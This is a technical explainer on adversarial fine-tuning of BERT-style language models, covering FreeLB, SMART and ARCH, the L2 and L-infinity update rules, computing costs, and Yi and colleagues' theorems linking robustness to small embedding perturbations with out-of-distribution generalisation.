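# Adversarial training during fine-tuning and out-of-distribution generalisation in BERT-style language models

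## Fine-tuning, changes of genre, and why embeddings are perturbed

Adversarial fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. At each training step, it slightly shifts the numbers that represent the words, in the direction that most increases the model's error, and then adjusts the model to predict the right label despite the shift. The idea comes from image recognition, where engineers use it to make models more resistant to tampered pictures. Language researchers have mainly used it to raise ordinary test scores. In *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) argued that it also makes a model better on kinds of text that were missing from its training data, and supported this with theorems and an experiment on BERT, a widely used language model.

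### How BERT represents and classifies a text

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments. A table holds one vector for each piece, called its word embedding, which has 768 numbers in the base version of the model. BERT adds two more vectors to it, one for the piece's position in the text and one for whether the piece belongs to the first or the second of two sentences. The sum then passes through 12 layers, each of which mixes in information from the other positions. The word embedding of "bank" is the same in every text, but the vector after the last layer depends on whether the neighbouring words concern rivers or loans.

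The numbers in the table, like all the other parameters, come from pretraining. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the pieces in each passage, hid most of them, and trained the network to guess the originals from the surrounding text. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence really followed another. The training text was 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of Wikipedia, none of which needed human labels.

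Fine-tuning is the first stage of training that uses labels. BERT places a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's vector after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text. Fine-tuning adds one new layer that turns this summary into a probability for each label. The loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and gradient descent lowers it by updating all 110 million parameters, including the embedding table. Devlin and colleagues made three passes over the labelled data for most tasks, and reported that any of their results took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Standard fine-tuning applies this procedure to unmodified inputs, and is the baseline for everything that follows.

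### Training on one source and testing on another

Labelled data comes from a particular source, and sources differ even when the task is the same. SST-2 and IMDb are both used to train models to judge whether a reviewer liked a film, but SST-2 contains brief verdicts by professional critics, while IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. The two differ considerably in length, vocabulary and manner. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, and it classified 91.9% of held-out SST-2 reviews and 87.5% of IMDb reviews correctly. The first figure is the in-distribution score, measured on held-out text from the training source. The second is the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, measured on text from a source or genre not used in training. The difference between them, here 4.4 points, is the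 generalisation gap. The results were similar when BERT was fine-tuned on IMDb, with 91.8% correct on IMDb and 87.6% on SST-2.

BERT's four-point drop is small, mostly because of pretraining. In the same study, an older recurrent network with fixed word vectors, trained on IMDb, fell from 89.9 to 63.7 on SST-2. Adversarial fine-tuning can therefore only improve on the drop that remains with BERT.

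The gap between in-distribution and OOD scores can shrink even when a model gets worse. If standard fine-tuning scores 92 on familiar text and 88 on unfamiliar text, and a new method scores 90 and 87, the gap narrows from 4 points to 3, although the new model is worse on both. The gap can also be negative if the unfamiliar source happens to be easier. The OOD score itself is a safer measure, and it has to be compared with the score from standard fine-tuning of the same pretrained model. *AutoTail-BSFGM* (2026), a paper on classifying Chinese scholarly texts that also perturbs embeddings during fine-tuning, notes that many apparent gains disappear against a baseline with the same encoder.

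### The min-max problem

The "adversarial" in the name goes back to a weakness of image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed that an imperceptible change to every pixel could make a good classifier confidently wrong. They explained that a weighted sum of *n* inputs, with weights of average size *m*, changes by ε*mn* if each input moves by ε in the unfavourable direction, so tiny changes to many thousands of inputs add up to a large one. As a remedy, they tried training on such altered images, recomputing them as the model changed.

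Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this into the general form that later work has used:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, *y* its label, *D* the distribution the examples come from, θ the model's parameters, *L* the loss, δ the perturbation vector, and ε the radius, which is the largest size δ may have. The inner problem is to find, for each example, the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss. The outer problem is to choose parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. With a radius of zero, the formula is standard training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm takes one or a few gradient steps on δ, called inner steps, before each update of θ. A model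 is input-robust if its loss changes little under any permitted perturbation.

The threat model is the set of permitted perturbations, usually a ball containing every perturbation up to a given radius in a given norm. The two norms that matter here are L2, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates, and L-infinity, the largest absolute coordinate. For an input with two coordinates and a radius of 1, the L2 ball is a disc and the L-infinity ball is a square. The perturbation (0.6, 0.8) lies on the edge of the disc and inside the square. The perturbation (1, 1) has an L2 norm of 1.41, so it lies outside the disc, but it is at a corner of the square.

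The worst-case perturbation differs between the disc and the square. If the loss rises by 3 for each unit along the first coordinate and by 4 along the second, the most harmful point of the disc is (0.6, 0.8), which raises the loss by 5, and the most harmful point of the square is (1, 1), which raises it by 7. Under an L-infinity limit, the worst-case perturbation moves every coordinate by the full radius, even one that hardly affects the loss. An L2 limit restricts the combined movement, so the worst-case perturbation moves most along the coordinates that affect the loss most. The same radius therefore allows a stronger perturbation under L-infinity than under L2. For one BERT embedding of 768 coordinates, the L2 distance from the centre of the L-infinity ball to a corner is about 28 times the radius.

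### Why words cannot be nudged

Changing a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 still gives a valid image, but no word is one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad". Words are usually encoded as one-hot vectors, which have a 1 at the word's position in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Adding 0.01 to an entry produces a vector that does not represent any word. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) describes this problem as an incompatibility in the expression *x* + δ, where *x* is a string of symbols and δ is a string of numbers.

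Word embeddings are numbers, though, and they are the earliest point in the network where small changes make sense. So in adversarial fine-tuning, the *x* in the formula is a text's sequence of word embeddings, and the perturbation is a vector added to it. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a version of the method for BERT and its relatives, perturbs only the word embeddings and leaves the position and sentence vectors unchanged.

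The shifted vectors usually match no real word, so no typed text would produce them. A vocabulary of 30,000 pieces is so sparse in a space of 768 dimensions that a small ball around one piece usually contains none of the others. Zhu and colleagues call an adversary of this kind strictly stronger than one who edits text, since it can reach points that no text reaches. That seems too generous as a general statement, because some text edits fall outside the ball. With a small radius, replacing "good" by "fine" may be a longer jump than the ball allows, and a typing error can break a word into quite different pieces. Cohen and colleagues, who apply embedding perturbation to adapters (small trainable additions to a frozen model), built separate variants with character edits and machine-reworded texts because norm balls do not cover these cases. The definition of the method therefore does not settle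 whether stability inside a small ball has any bearing on a change of genre, which alters nearly every word.

Training on texts with substituted words differs from perturbing embeddings because its inputs remain real text. However, Zhu and colleagues note that it is hard to be sure a substitution leaves the label correct without human checking. Domain-adversarial training is another method, which trains features from which a second classifier cannot tell a text's domain. This requires text from the target domain, which adversarial fine-tuning never uses.

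### The first results on text

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied adversarial training to text classifiers two years before BERT. Their model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes words one after another, and they first pretrained it to predict the next word. Adversarial training on pixels can be justified as a defence against attackers, but they recognised that this justification does not apply to embeddings, because an attacker has no access to the embedding layer and a perturbed embedding "does not map to any word". They therefore proposed the method only as a regulariser, a constraint during training that discourages overfitting.

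One obstacle was a cheap escape. A perturbation of fixed length matters only in relation to the length of the embeddings, so the network could make the perturbation harmless by learning enormous embeddings. Miyato and colleagues closed this route by normalising. From each word's embedding they subtracted the average embedding and then divided by the standard deviation, with both figures weighted by how often each word occurs in the training data. (Zhu and colleagues later dropped this requirement for BERT.) The perturbation itself took one inner step under an L2 limit. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings of a text, strung together, the perturbation is

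$$r = \epsilon\, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

and training minimises the loss on the clean text plus the loss on the perturbed one. They also tried a variant, virtual adversarial training, that needs no labels: it penalises any change between the model's prediction on the clean text and its prediction on the perturbed text. This let them use large stocks of unlabelled reviews.

Test error rates, in per cent, from Miyato and colleagues:

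| Data | Baseline | Random noise | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 7.39 | 7.20 | 6.21 | 5.91 |
| Elec (product reviews) | 6.24 | – | 5.61 | 5.54 |
| RCV1 (news topics) | 7.40 | – | 7.12 | 7.05 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | 17.9 | – | 16.8 | 19.1 |

The noise column is the most informative control. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so random noise of a given length barely changes the loss, while an adversarial perturbation of the same length raises it every time. On IMDb, noise achieved about a sixth of the adversarial improvement, which suggests that the direction matters. The margin was less clear on DBpedia, where noise achieved nearly half the improvement, and on IMDb when noise was also applied to unlabelled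 reviews, which brought the error down to 6.78. Only the variant without labels failed on Rotten Tomatoes. Miyato and colleagues suspected that, because the labelled snippets were few and very short, the penalty on unlabelled text had outweighed the task itself.

Pretraining places the embeddings of "good" and "bad" close together because the two adjectives occur in the same positions. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", and after adversarial training it was the nineteenth. This fits the intended mechanism rather well. If a small shift in the embeddings must not reverse the predicted sentiment of a review, words that do reverse it have to move apart.

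These scores are all in-distribution, because Miyato and colleagues tested each classifier on text from the source it was trained on. The results don't show how the classifiers would perform on a different genre.

### Why a gain on clean text was surprising

People who knew adversarial training from images expected it to lower accuracy. The image classifier of Mądry and colleagues got 95.2% of clean test pictures right after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and 87.3% after adversarial training. The loss has persisted. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. The adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an L-infinity limit, 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 under an L2 limit, and 8.5 points on the much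 larger ImageNet. Only two models beat their matched baseline, each by less than half a point.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, used an artificial task to prove that this loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. One feature of the input agrees with the label 95% of the time. Many other features are each only weakly related to the label, but their average predicts it more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary classifier relies on the average. An adversary who may shift every feature slightly can make all the weak features favour the wrong label at once, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that ignores the weak features. It is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, about four points below the ordinary classifier's accuracy on clean data.

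Zhu and colleagues called the improvement in language models surprising and reported a further gain, raising BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Adversarial training can also help image models, which makes the contrast less stark. Tsipras and colleagues found that it improves clean accuracy when training examples are few, most visibly on handwritten digits, and the labelled sets used for fine-tuning are often small. The smallest GLUE set that Devlin and colleagues report on has 2,500 examples. The choice of radius probably matters as much. Image researchers who care about security fix the radius in advance and accept the loss of accuracy. Miyato and colleagues chose theirs by its score on validation data, so they would have rejected a radius that reduced accuracy.

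There are exceptions for both images and text. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training to cut a digit classifier's error from 0.94% to 0.84%. Yi and colleagues saw no loss on clean CIFAR-10 pictures under an L2 limit (94.9% against 94.8%). In their text experiments, in-distribution accuracy held or rose slightly on both sets of film reviews but mostly fell on a task of rating how similar two sentences are. For a model trained and tested on image captions, the correlation with human ratings, on a scale to 100, was 98.4 under standard fine-tuning, 97.8 with an L2 limit and 96.4 with an L-infinity limit.

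## How adversarial fine-tuning is carried out, step by step

Before each weight update, adversarial fine-tuning runs the batch of texts through the network several times to estimate the worst permitted perturbation. Published methods differ mainly in how they use this estimate in the update.

### One training step

Take a batch of 32 film reviews. The word embeddings of a review of 100 pieces form a table of 100 × 768 = 76,800 numbers, and the perturbation δ for that review is a table of the same size. One training step then runs as follows:

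1. The program sets δ to zero or to small random numbers.
2. It adds δ to the word embeddings, runs the model forward and computes the loss on the correct label.
3. It runs a backward pass, which computes gradients layer by layer from the loss back to the input. The result is the rate at which the loss rises with each of the 76,800 coordinates of δ.
4. It moves δ a short distance in a direction that raises the loss, and leaves the weights alone. If δ has left the ball, the program replaces it with the nearest point inside. This is the projection.
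5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has taken K inner steps.
6. It runs the model once more with the final δ, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Step 6 treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. If δ is at an exact maximum, this doesn't affect the weight gradient, because a small shift in δ there hardly changes the loss. Yi and colleagues use this in their proof that the procedure converges. After only a few inner steps, δ is not at the exact maximum, so the weight gradient is an approximation.

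The radius usually applies to the whole text, not to each word. Zhu and colleagues, for example, limit the L2 norm of all the coordinates together. A perturbation of length 1.0, spread evenly, moves each piece by 0.1 in a text of 100 pieces but by only 0.05 in a text of 400, so words in longer texts move less. The program discards the perturbations after training, so the finished model reads ordinary embeddings and takes no longer to classify a text than a model from standard fine-tuning.

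### The update rules for L2 and L-infinity

Let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, and α the step size. Under an L2 limit, an inner step divides the gradient by its length, as Miyato and colleagues did, but moves a distance α instead of the full radius:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{2}\!\left(\delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

Under an L-infinity limit, it keeps only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, and moves every coordinate by α:

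$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\infty}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\big)$$

The symbol Π stands for the projection. The L2 projection leaves δ unchanged if its norm is at most ε, and otherwise scales δ down to norm ε. The L-infinity projection clips each coordinate separately to the range [−ε, ε].

Suppose a text has only three coordinates. The perturbation so far is (0.6, 0, 0), the gradient is (2, −2, 1), the radius is 1 and the step size is 0.6. The gradient has an L2 norm of 3, so the L2 step is 0.6 × (2, −2, 1) / 3 = (0.4, −0.4, 0.2), and the perturbation becomes (1.0, −0.4, 0.2). Its norm is 1.095, just outside the ball. The projection divides every coordinate by 1.095, which gives (0.91, −0.37, 0.18).

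With the same numbers, the L-infinity step is 0.6 × (1, −1, 1) = (0.6, −0.6, 0.6), and the perturbation becomes (1.2, −0.6, 0.6). Only the first coordinate exceeds the radius, so the projection cuts it to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, giving (1, −0.6, 0.6). The third coordinate affects the loss half as much as the other two, so before the projection the L2 step moves it half as far, while the L-infinity step moves all three equally far. Multiplying each coordinate's change after projection by its gradient and adding the results gives an expected rise in the loss of about 1.5 for L2 and 2.6 for L-infinity.

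Neither rule depends on the size of the gradient. When the model already classifies a text confidently, the loss is nearly flat and the gradient may be tiny. A step proportional to the gradient would barely perturb such a text, whereas a step of fixed length perturbs easy and hard texts alike.

### FreeLB

In the procedure above, only the last pass changes the weights. But each backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also produce the weight gradient with almost no extra computation. FreeAT, an earlier algorithm for images, used this to update the weights after every inner step. The drawback is that each perturbation is then applied to a model that has changed since the perturbation was computed. Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", also collects weight gradients during the inner steps, but accumulates them and applies them all at once.

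FreeLB starts each perturbation at random. It draws every coordinate uniformly between −ε and ε and divides it by the square root of the number of coordinates, which makes the starting perturbation about 0.58ε long. It then runs K forward and backward passes, and after each of them moves δ by the L2 rule. Finally it updates the weights with the average of the K weight gradients, where τ is the learning rate:

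$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta_t,\, y)$$

The effect resembles training on a batch K times as large, with K different perturbations of each text. Zhu and colleagues expected this to generalise better than training on one perturbation per text, because the model has to be stable at several distances from the original.

The sum stops at *K* − 1, so the perturbation from the last inner step is never used to update the weights. The sum also includes δ₀, the random start, which is not adversarial. Zhu and colleagues used three inner steps on the smaller GLUE tasks and two on the larger ones. With two steps, half of each weight update comes from random noise and half from a perturbation after one inner step. FreeLB is therefore a milder form of adversarial training than the min-max formula suggests.

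Dropout complicates the inner steps further. To discourage overfitting, it switches off a random selection of the model's internal units at every forward pass during training. If the selection changes between inner steps, each step improves the perturbation against a slightly different network. Zhu and colleagues therefore draw the selection, called the dropout mask, once per batch and reuse it in every inner step. They tested this on RoBERTa-large, a 356-million-parameter model that shares BERT's design but had more pretraining. On RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, standard fine-tuning scored 85.6, FreeLB with changing masks scored 87.1, and FreeLB with a fixed mask scored 88.1. On CoLA, which tests whether a sentence is grammatical, the three scores were 67.6, 69.3 and 71.1. The fixed mask accounted for about 40% of FreeLB's gain over standard fine-tuning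 on RTE and about half on CoLA.

### How much FreeLB raised scores on GLUE

BERT-base's average GLUE score rose from 78.3 to 79.4, using single models that the benchmark's server scored on hidden labels. The baseline was the result published by Devlin and colleagues, not a new run with the same code. Scores rose on seven of the nine tasks, with the largest gain on RTE (66.4 to 70.1), and stayed the same on one. On MRPC, a paraphrase detection task, the F1 score, which balances missed paraphrases against false alarms, fell from 88.9 to 88.1.

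MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, has separate test sets for genres that appear in its training data and genres that do not. FreeLB raised BERT-base's accuracy from 84.6 to 85.7 on the familiar genres and from 83.4 to 84.6 on the unfamiliar ones. These improvements are almost equal, so this early result gives little sign that FreeLB helps more on unfamiliar text.

Zhu and colleagues ran each method on RoBERTa-large five times with different random seeds. The table covers the five tasks on which they also reran standard fine-tuning, and shows the median development-set score with the standard deviation in brackets. "PGD" is the method of Mądry and colleagues, which updates the weights using only the final perturbation.

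| Task (training examples) | Standard | PGD | FreeAT | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, entailment (2,500) | 85.61 (1.7) | 87.41 (0.9) | 86.69 (15) | 88.13 (1.2) |
| MRPC, paraphrase (3,700) | 90.69 (0.5) | 90.93 (0.2) | 90.69 (0.4) | 91.42 (0.7) |
| STS-B, similarity (7,000) | 92.20 (0.2) | 92.43 (7) | 92.40 (0.3) | 92.67 (0.08) |
| CoLA, grammaticality (8,500) | 67.57 (1.3) | 69.67 (1.2) | 68.80 (1.3) | 71.12 (0.9) |
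| SST-2, sentiment (67,000) | 96.56 (0.3) | 96.44 (0.1) | 96.10 (0.2) | 96.79 (0.2) |

The two large deviations, 15 and 7, each arose because one of the five runs failed to train. FreeLB has the highest median on every task, and its gains on CoLA and STS-B are much larger than the spread between seeds. On SST-2, the sentiment task that Yi and colleagues later used, its gain of 0.23 is about as large as the spread. PGD and FreeAT scored slightly below standard fine-tuning on that task. On the three largest tasks, FreeLB scored 0.3 to 0.4 points above the published RoBERTa figures.

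The smaller gains may come partly from tuning. FreeLB has three settings that standard fine-tuning lacks (radius, step size and number of inner steps), and Zhu and colleagues chose them separately for each task, with radii from 0.15 to 0.6. Scores on hidden test labels rose less. On the GLUE server, the average over all tasks rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with seven FreeLB models voting on each task. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, FreeLB raised the development score from 77.6 to 78.8, but its test score of 72.2 was only 0.1 above the published score for standard fine-tuning of RoBERTa.

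### SMART

SMART (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019), the other main form of the method, came out two months after FreeLB. It is meant to keep a huge model with few labelled examples from overfitting them and losing what it learned in pretraining. It adds two terms to the ordinary loss. One penalises changes in the model's output when the embeddings shift slightly, and the other restrains each update of the weights.

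With the penalty on output changes, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell_s\big(f(x_i+\delta;\theta),\,f(x_i;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

*f* is the model's output, a list of probabilities for the labels, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For classification, ℓₛ is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two lists of probabilities *p* and *q* differ. It is the sum over all labels of (*p* − *q*) log(*p*/*q*). When the output is a single number, such as a similarity rating, ℓₛ is the squared difference. The correct label *y* appears only in the first term; the penalty compares two of the model's own outputs, as in the virtual adversarial training of Miyato and colleagues.

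FreeLB and SMART can select different perturbations for the same text. Suppose the model gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.80. Perturbation A lowers this to 0.70, and perturbation B raises it to 0.95. A worst-case label loss treats A as worse, because A raises the loss from 0.22 to 0.36, while B lowers it to 0.05. SMART's penalty is larger for B, with a divergence of 0.23 against 0.05 for A, because it measures how much the output changes. SMART therefore discourages any change in the output, while a worst-case label loss discourages only changes that lower the correct label's probability.

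However, both objectives contain a clean term and a stability term. Yi and colleagues point out that the worst-case label loss equals the loss on the clean text plus the largest increase that a permitted perturbation can cause. These two terms always have equal weight, whereas SMART weights its stability term by an adjustable λ, for which Jiang and colleagues tried values of 1, 3 and 5.

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* that the difference between a worst-case label loss and a penalty on output changes matters most when labels are unreliable. Their example is predicting hidden words in pretraining, where several words often fit the gap. A worst-case label loss trains the model to predict the word that happened to be in the text, even after the shift. A penalty on output changes only requires the model to give the same answer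 as before the shift. Labels in fine-tuning are usually cleaner, so this argument is weaker there.

SMART takes one inner step per update, under an L-infinity limit. It has to start from random noise, because at δ = 0 the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed inputs are identical, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Jiang and colleagues set the radius to 0.00001 and the step size to 0.001, a hundred times larger. They divide the gradient by its largest coordinate instead of taking signs, but with a step this large the projection pushes most coordinates with a non-negligible gradient to the edge of the ball, so the result is close to a sign step. It is less clear why the radius is so small. The divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change in the probabilities, and a shift from 0.800 to 0.799 gives only about 0.000006. Unless the model's output changes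 very steeply with its input, a penalty of that size adds almost nothing to the loss.

SMART's restraint on weight updates adds a further penalty, μ times the average of

$$\ell_s\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,f(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\big)$$

where θ̃ₜ is a running average of the weights from earlier updates. It limits how far an update can move the model, but measures the distance by the change in the model's answers and not by the change in the weights themselves. Weights that have no influence on the answers can still move freely. The average covers roughly the last hundred updates early in training and the last thousand later on. Over a long run, the reference point itself can therefore drift away from the pretrained model. Jiang and colleagues nonetheless expected this term to preserve knowledge from pretraining.

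They also removed each term in turn from SMART on BERT-base. Accuracy on the development sets was:

| Version | MNLI (393,000 examples) | RTE (2,500 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 |
| SMART without the perturbation penalty | 84.8 | 70.8 |
| SMART without the restraint on updates | 85.4 | 71.2 |

Removing the perturbation penalty removes most of SMART's gain on MNLI. On RTE, however, restraining the updates without any perturbation gives 7.3 of the 7.7 points gained. A large gain from SMART on a small data set is therefore weak evidence that perturbations help. The same caution applies to Jiang and colleagues' claim that SMART helps with shifts between domains. Liu and colleagues dropped the restraint because it slowed training.

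### The settings in the 2021 experiment

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base with a worst-case label loss, not with SMART's penalty. They used the same settings for all their text data sets: a batch size of 32, a learning rate of 0.00003 that fell linearly to zero, a dropout rate of 0.1, and at most ten passes over the training data. Standard and adversarial fine-tuning shared these values. The adversarial versions took three inner steps, with these limits:

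| | Radius | Step size |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| L-infinity | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The perturbations differ in strength by less than the thousandfold difference in radius suggests, because the L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately. Using the same set of values for every task also limits the tuning effects that may have inflated FreeLB's smaller gains.

Under the L-infinity limit, a coordinate that starts at zero and keeps moving the same way reaches the edge of the ball after two steps. The third step can only change coordinates whose gradient has switched sign. In the L2 version, if each step has a fixed length of 0.1, three steps cover at most 0.3, less than a third of the radius of 1.0. Even with FreeLB's random start, about 0.58 long at this radius, the perturbation would stay inside the ball, so the projection would never act. How far the perturbation is pushed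 in a harmful direction would then depend little on the nominal radius and more on the step size.

This calculation assumes that Yi and colleagues divided the gradient by its length, as Zhu and colleagues do in FreeLB. Yi and colleagues describe their training on text as similar to FreeLB, but their printed algorithm adds the raw gradient multiplied by the step size, which would make the distance covered depend on how steep the loss is for each text. For L-infinity, they replaced the gradient with its sign to find stronger perturbations. It is also unclear from their description whether they averaged the weight gradients over the inner steps, as in FreeLB, or used a separate final pass, as in their printed algorithm.

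### The cost in computing

Standard fine-tuning needs one forward and one backward pass per weight update. With *K* inner steps and a separate final pass, adversarial fine-tuning needs *K* + 1 of each. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, count a standard update as 3 units and an adversarial one as 3 + 3*K*. They replace the inner steps with random noise, which reduces the total to 4 units.

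| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Random noise instead of inner steps | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| One inner step and a separate final pass | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| FreeLB, K = 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Three inner steps and a separate final pass | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The FreeLB row follows the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, in which every pass also contributes to the weight update. Aghajanyan and colleagues give FreeLB the same count as SMART, 3 + 3*S*. This matches the row if *S* includes only inner steps whose result is used, since FreeLB discards the result of the last step. Their count for SMART appears to leave out the restraint on weight updates, which needs another forward pass through the averaged copy of the model.

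By these counts, the experiment of Yi and colleagues needed three or four times as much computation as its baseline. SST-2 has about 67,000 training examples, so ten passes at a batch size of 32 take roughly 21,000 weight updates. Standard fine-tuning needs 21,000 forward and backward passes, while three inner steps with a separate final pass need 84,000. Given the times that Devlin and colleagues reported, adversarial fine-tuning of BERT-base would still take well under a day on the same hardware. However, the comparison matches the two models only on weight updates, not on computation. The computation used for the adversarial run could instead be used for several standard runs, from which one could keep the best model or combine them.

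Reusing perturbations can avoid most of the extra computation. *ARCH* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) computes a perturbation for each text once every several passes over the data and trains on the stored version in between. With three inner steps every fifth pass, the average computation falls to 5.6 units per update. Fine-tuning BERT-base on SST-2 for ten passes took about half as long with ARCH as with FreeLB or SMART. On a large translation task, ARCH took 176 hours of processor time, compared with 576 for SMART.

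A stored perturbation no longer points in the most harmful direction for the current model, because the weights have changed since it was computed. Yet Zuo and colleagues reported GLUE development scores 0.7 points higher on average than those of existing methods. They attribute this to steadier training, since the same perturbed text is reused several times. A close approximation to the worst case does not seem necessary, at least for in-distribution scores.

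## The view that robustness to small perturbations produces transfer

If a model's loss barely changes when a text's word embeddings shift slightly, its loss should also be low on text from a new source, provided that the new text amounts to familiar text with slightly shifted embeddings. Yi and colleagues formalised this idea by proving that adversarial training produces input-robust models and that such models do well on every distribution close enough to the training distribution.

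### OOD error as a worst case

"Close" here means a small Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, is the smallest possible root-mean-square distance moved, measured in the L2 norm. The infinity-Wasserstein distance, W∞, is the smallest possible value of the longest single move, measured in the L-infinity norm. If one text in a hundred has to move by 1 along a single coordinate and the rest stay put, W₂ is 0.1 and W∞ is 1.

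Let *P*₀ be the training distribution, *R*(*P*) the average loss under a distribution *P*, and *R*ₙ the average loss on the *n* training texts. Yi and colleagues define the OOD error at radius *r* as

$$\mathcal{E}(r)=\Big|\sup_{W_p(P_0,P)\le r}R(P)\;-\;R_n\Big|$$

The OOD error is the gap between the training loss and the worst average loss under any distribution within *r*. Fine-tuning usually brings the training loss close to zero, so the OOD error is approximately the worst-case loss. When *r* = 0, the OOD error is the ordinary gap between training and test loss. Only the distribution of texts may shift, while the rule that links a text to its label stays the same.

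A model is input-robust at radius *r* and level κ if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le r}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)\big|\Big]\le\kappa$$

where *L*(*x*) is the loss on text *x*. The condition concerns an average, so a few fragile texts do no harm if the others are stable.

### From shifted distributions to shifted texts

The argument rests on a lemma about W∞:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r}R(P)=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le r}L(x+\delta)\Big]$$

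The left side searches over whole distributions, while the right side perturbs one text at a time. Moving every text to the worst point in its ball produces a permitted distribution, because no text moves further than *r*. No permitted distribution has a higher average loss, because each one arises from moving every text by at most *r*, which cannot raise a text's loss above the maximum in its ball. The two sides are therefore equal. For example, if two equally common texts have losses of 0.2 and 0.4 that can rise to at most 0.3 and 0.8 within the radius, both sides equal 0.55.

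Adversarial training minimises the right-hand side, except that it averages over *n* training texts and not over the whole distribution. To deal with this difference, Yi and colleagues divide the input space into *N* cells, each at most *r* across. An unseen text in the same cell as a training text is at most *r* away from it. A shift can add another *r*, so the shifted text ends up within 2*r* of the training text. If the model is robust at radius 2*r* and level κ, this costs at most κ on average. The remaining error comes from chance, because the share of training texts in a cell can differ from the cell's true probability, and a standard inequality limits how large these differences get. The result is Theorem 1. For any shift up to *r*, with probability at least 1 − *q*,

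$$\mathcal{E}\le\kappa+M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2B/r^2+1}\log 2+2\log(1/q)}{n}}$$

*M* is the largest possible loss, *d* is the number of input coordinates, and *B* is the diameter of the data, meaning the largest L1 distance (sum of absolute differences) between two inputs. The term that raises 2*d* to a power is an upper limit on the number of cells. The bound doesn't include the number of model parameters, which Yi and colleagues count as an advantage over earlier bounds that grow with model size.

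### The L2 version and the training guarantee

W₂ limits only the average distance, so the lemma fails when the worst distribution leaves most texts unchanged and moves a few a long way. Theorem 2 handles this case with Markov's inequality, which implies that at most a share κ of the texts can move further than *r*/κ. The proof assigns the maximum loss *M* to those texts and uses robustness for the rest. In the bound, κ becomes (*M* + 1)κ, and the model must be robust over a radius of 2*r*/κ, which is twenty times the shift *r* at κ = 0.1. As κ shrinks, this radius grows until the ball covers all the data, and only a model with almost constant output can satisfy the condition.

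By Theorem 3, the adversarial training loss after *T* weight updates is within order 1/*T* of its lowest achievable value, if the number of inner steps grows with the logarithm of *T*. A low adversarial loss implies robustness. If the worst-case loss averages at most κ, a perturbation can raise the loss by at most κ on average and, because the loss is never negative, lower it by at most κ on average. The model is therefore robust at level 2κ.

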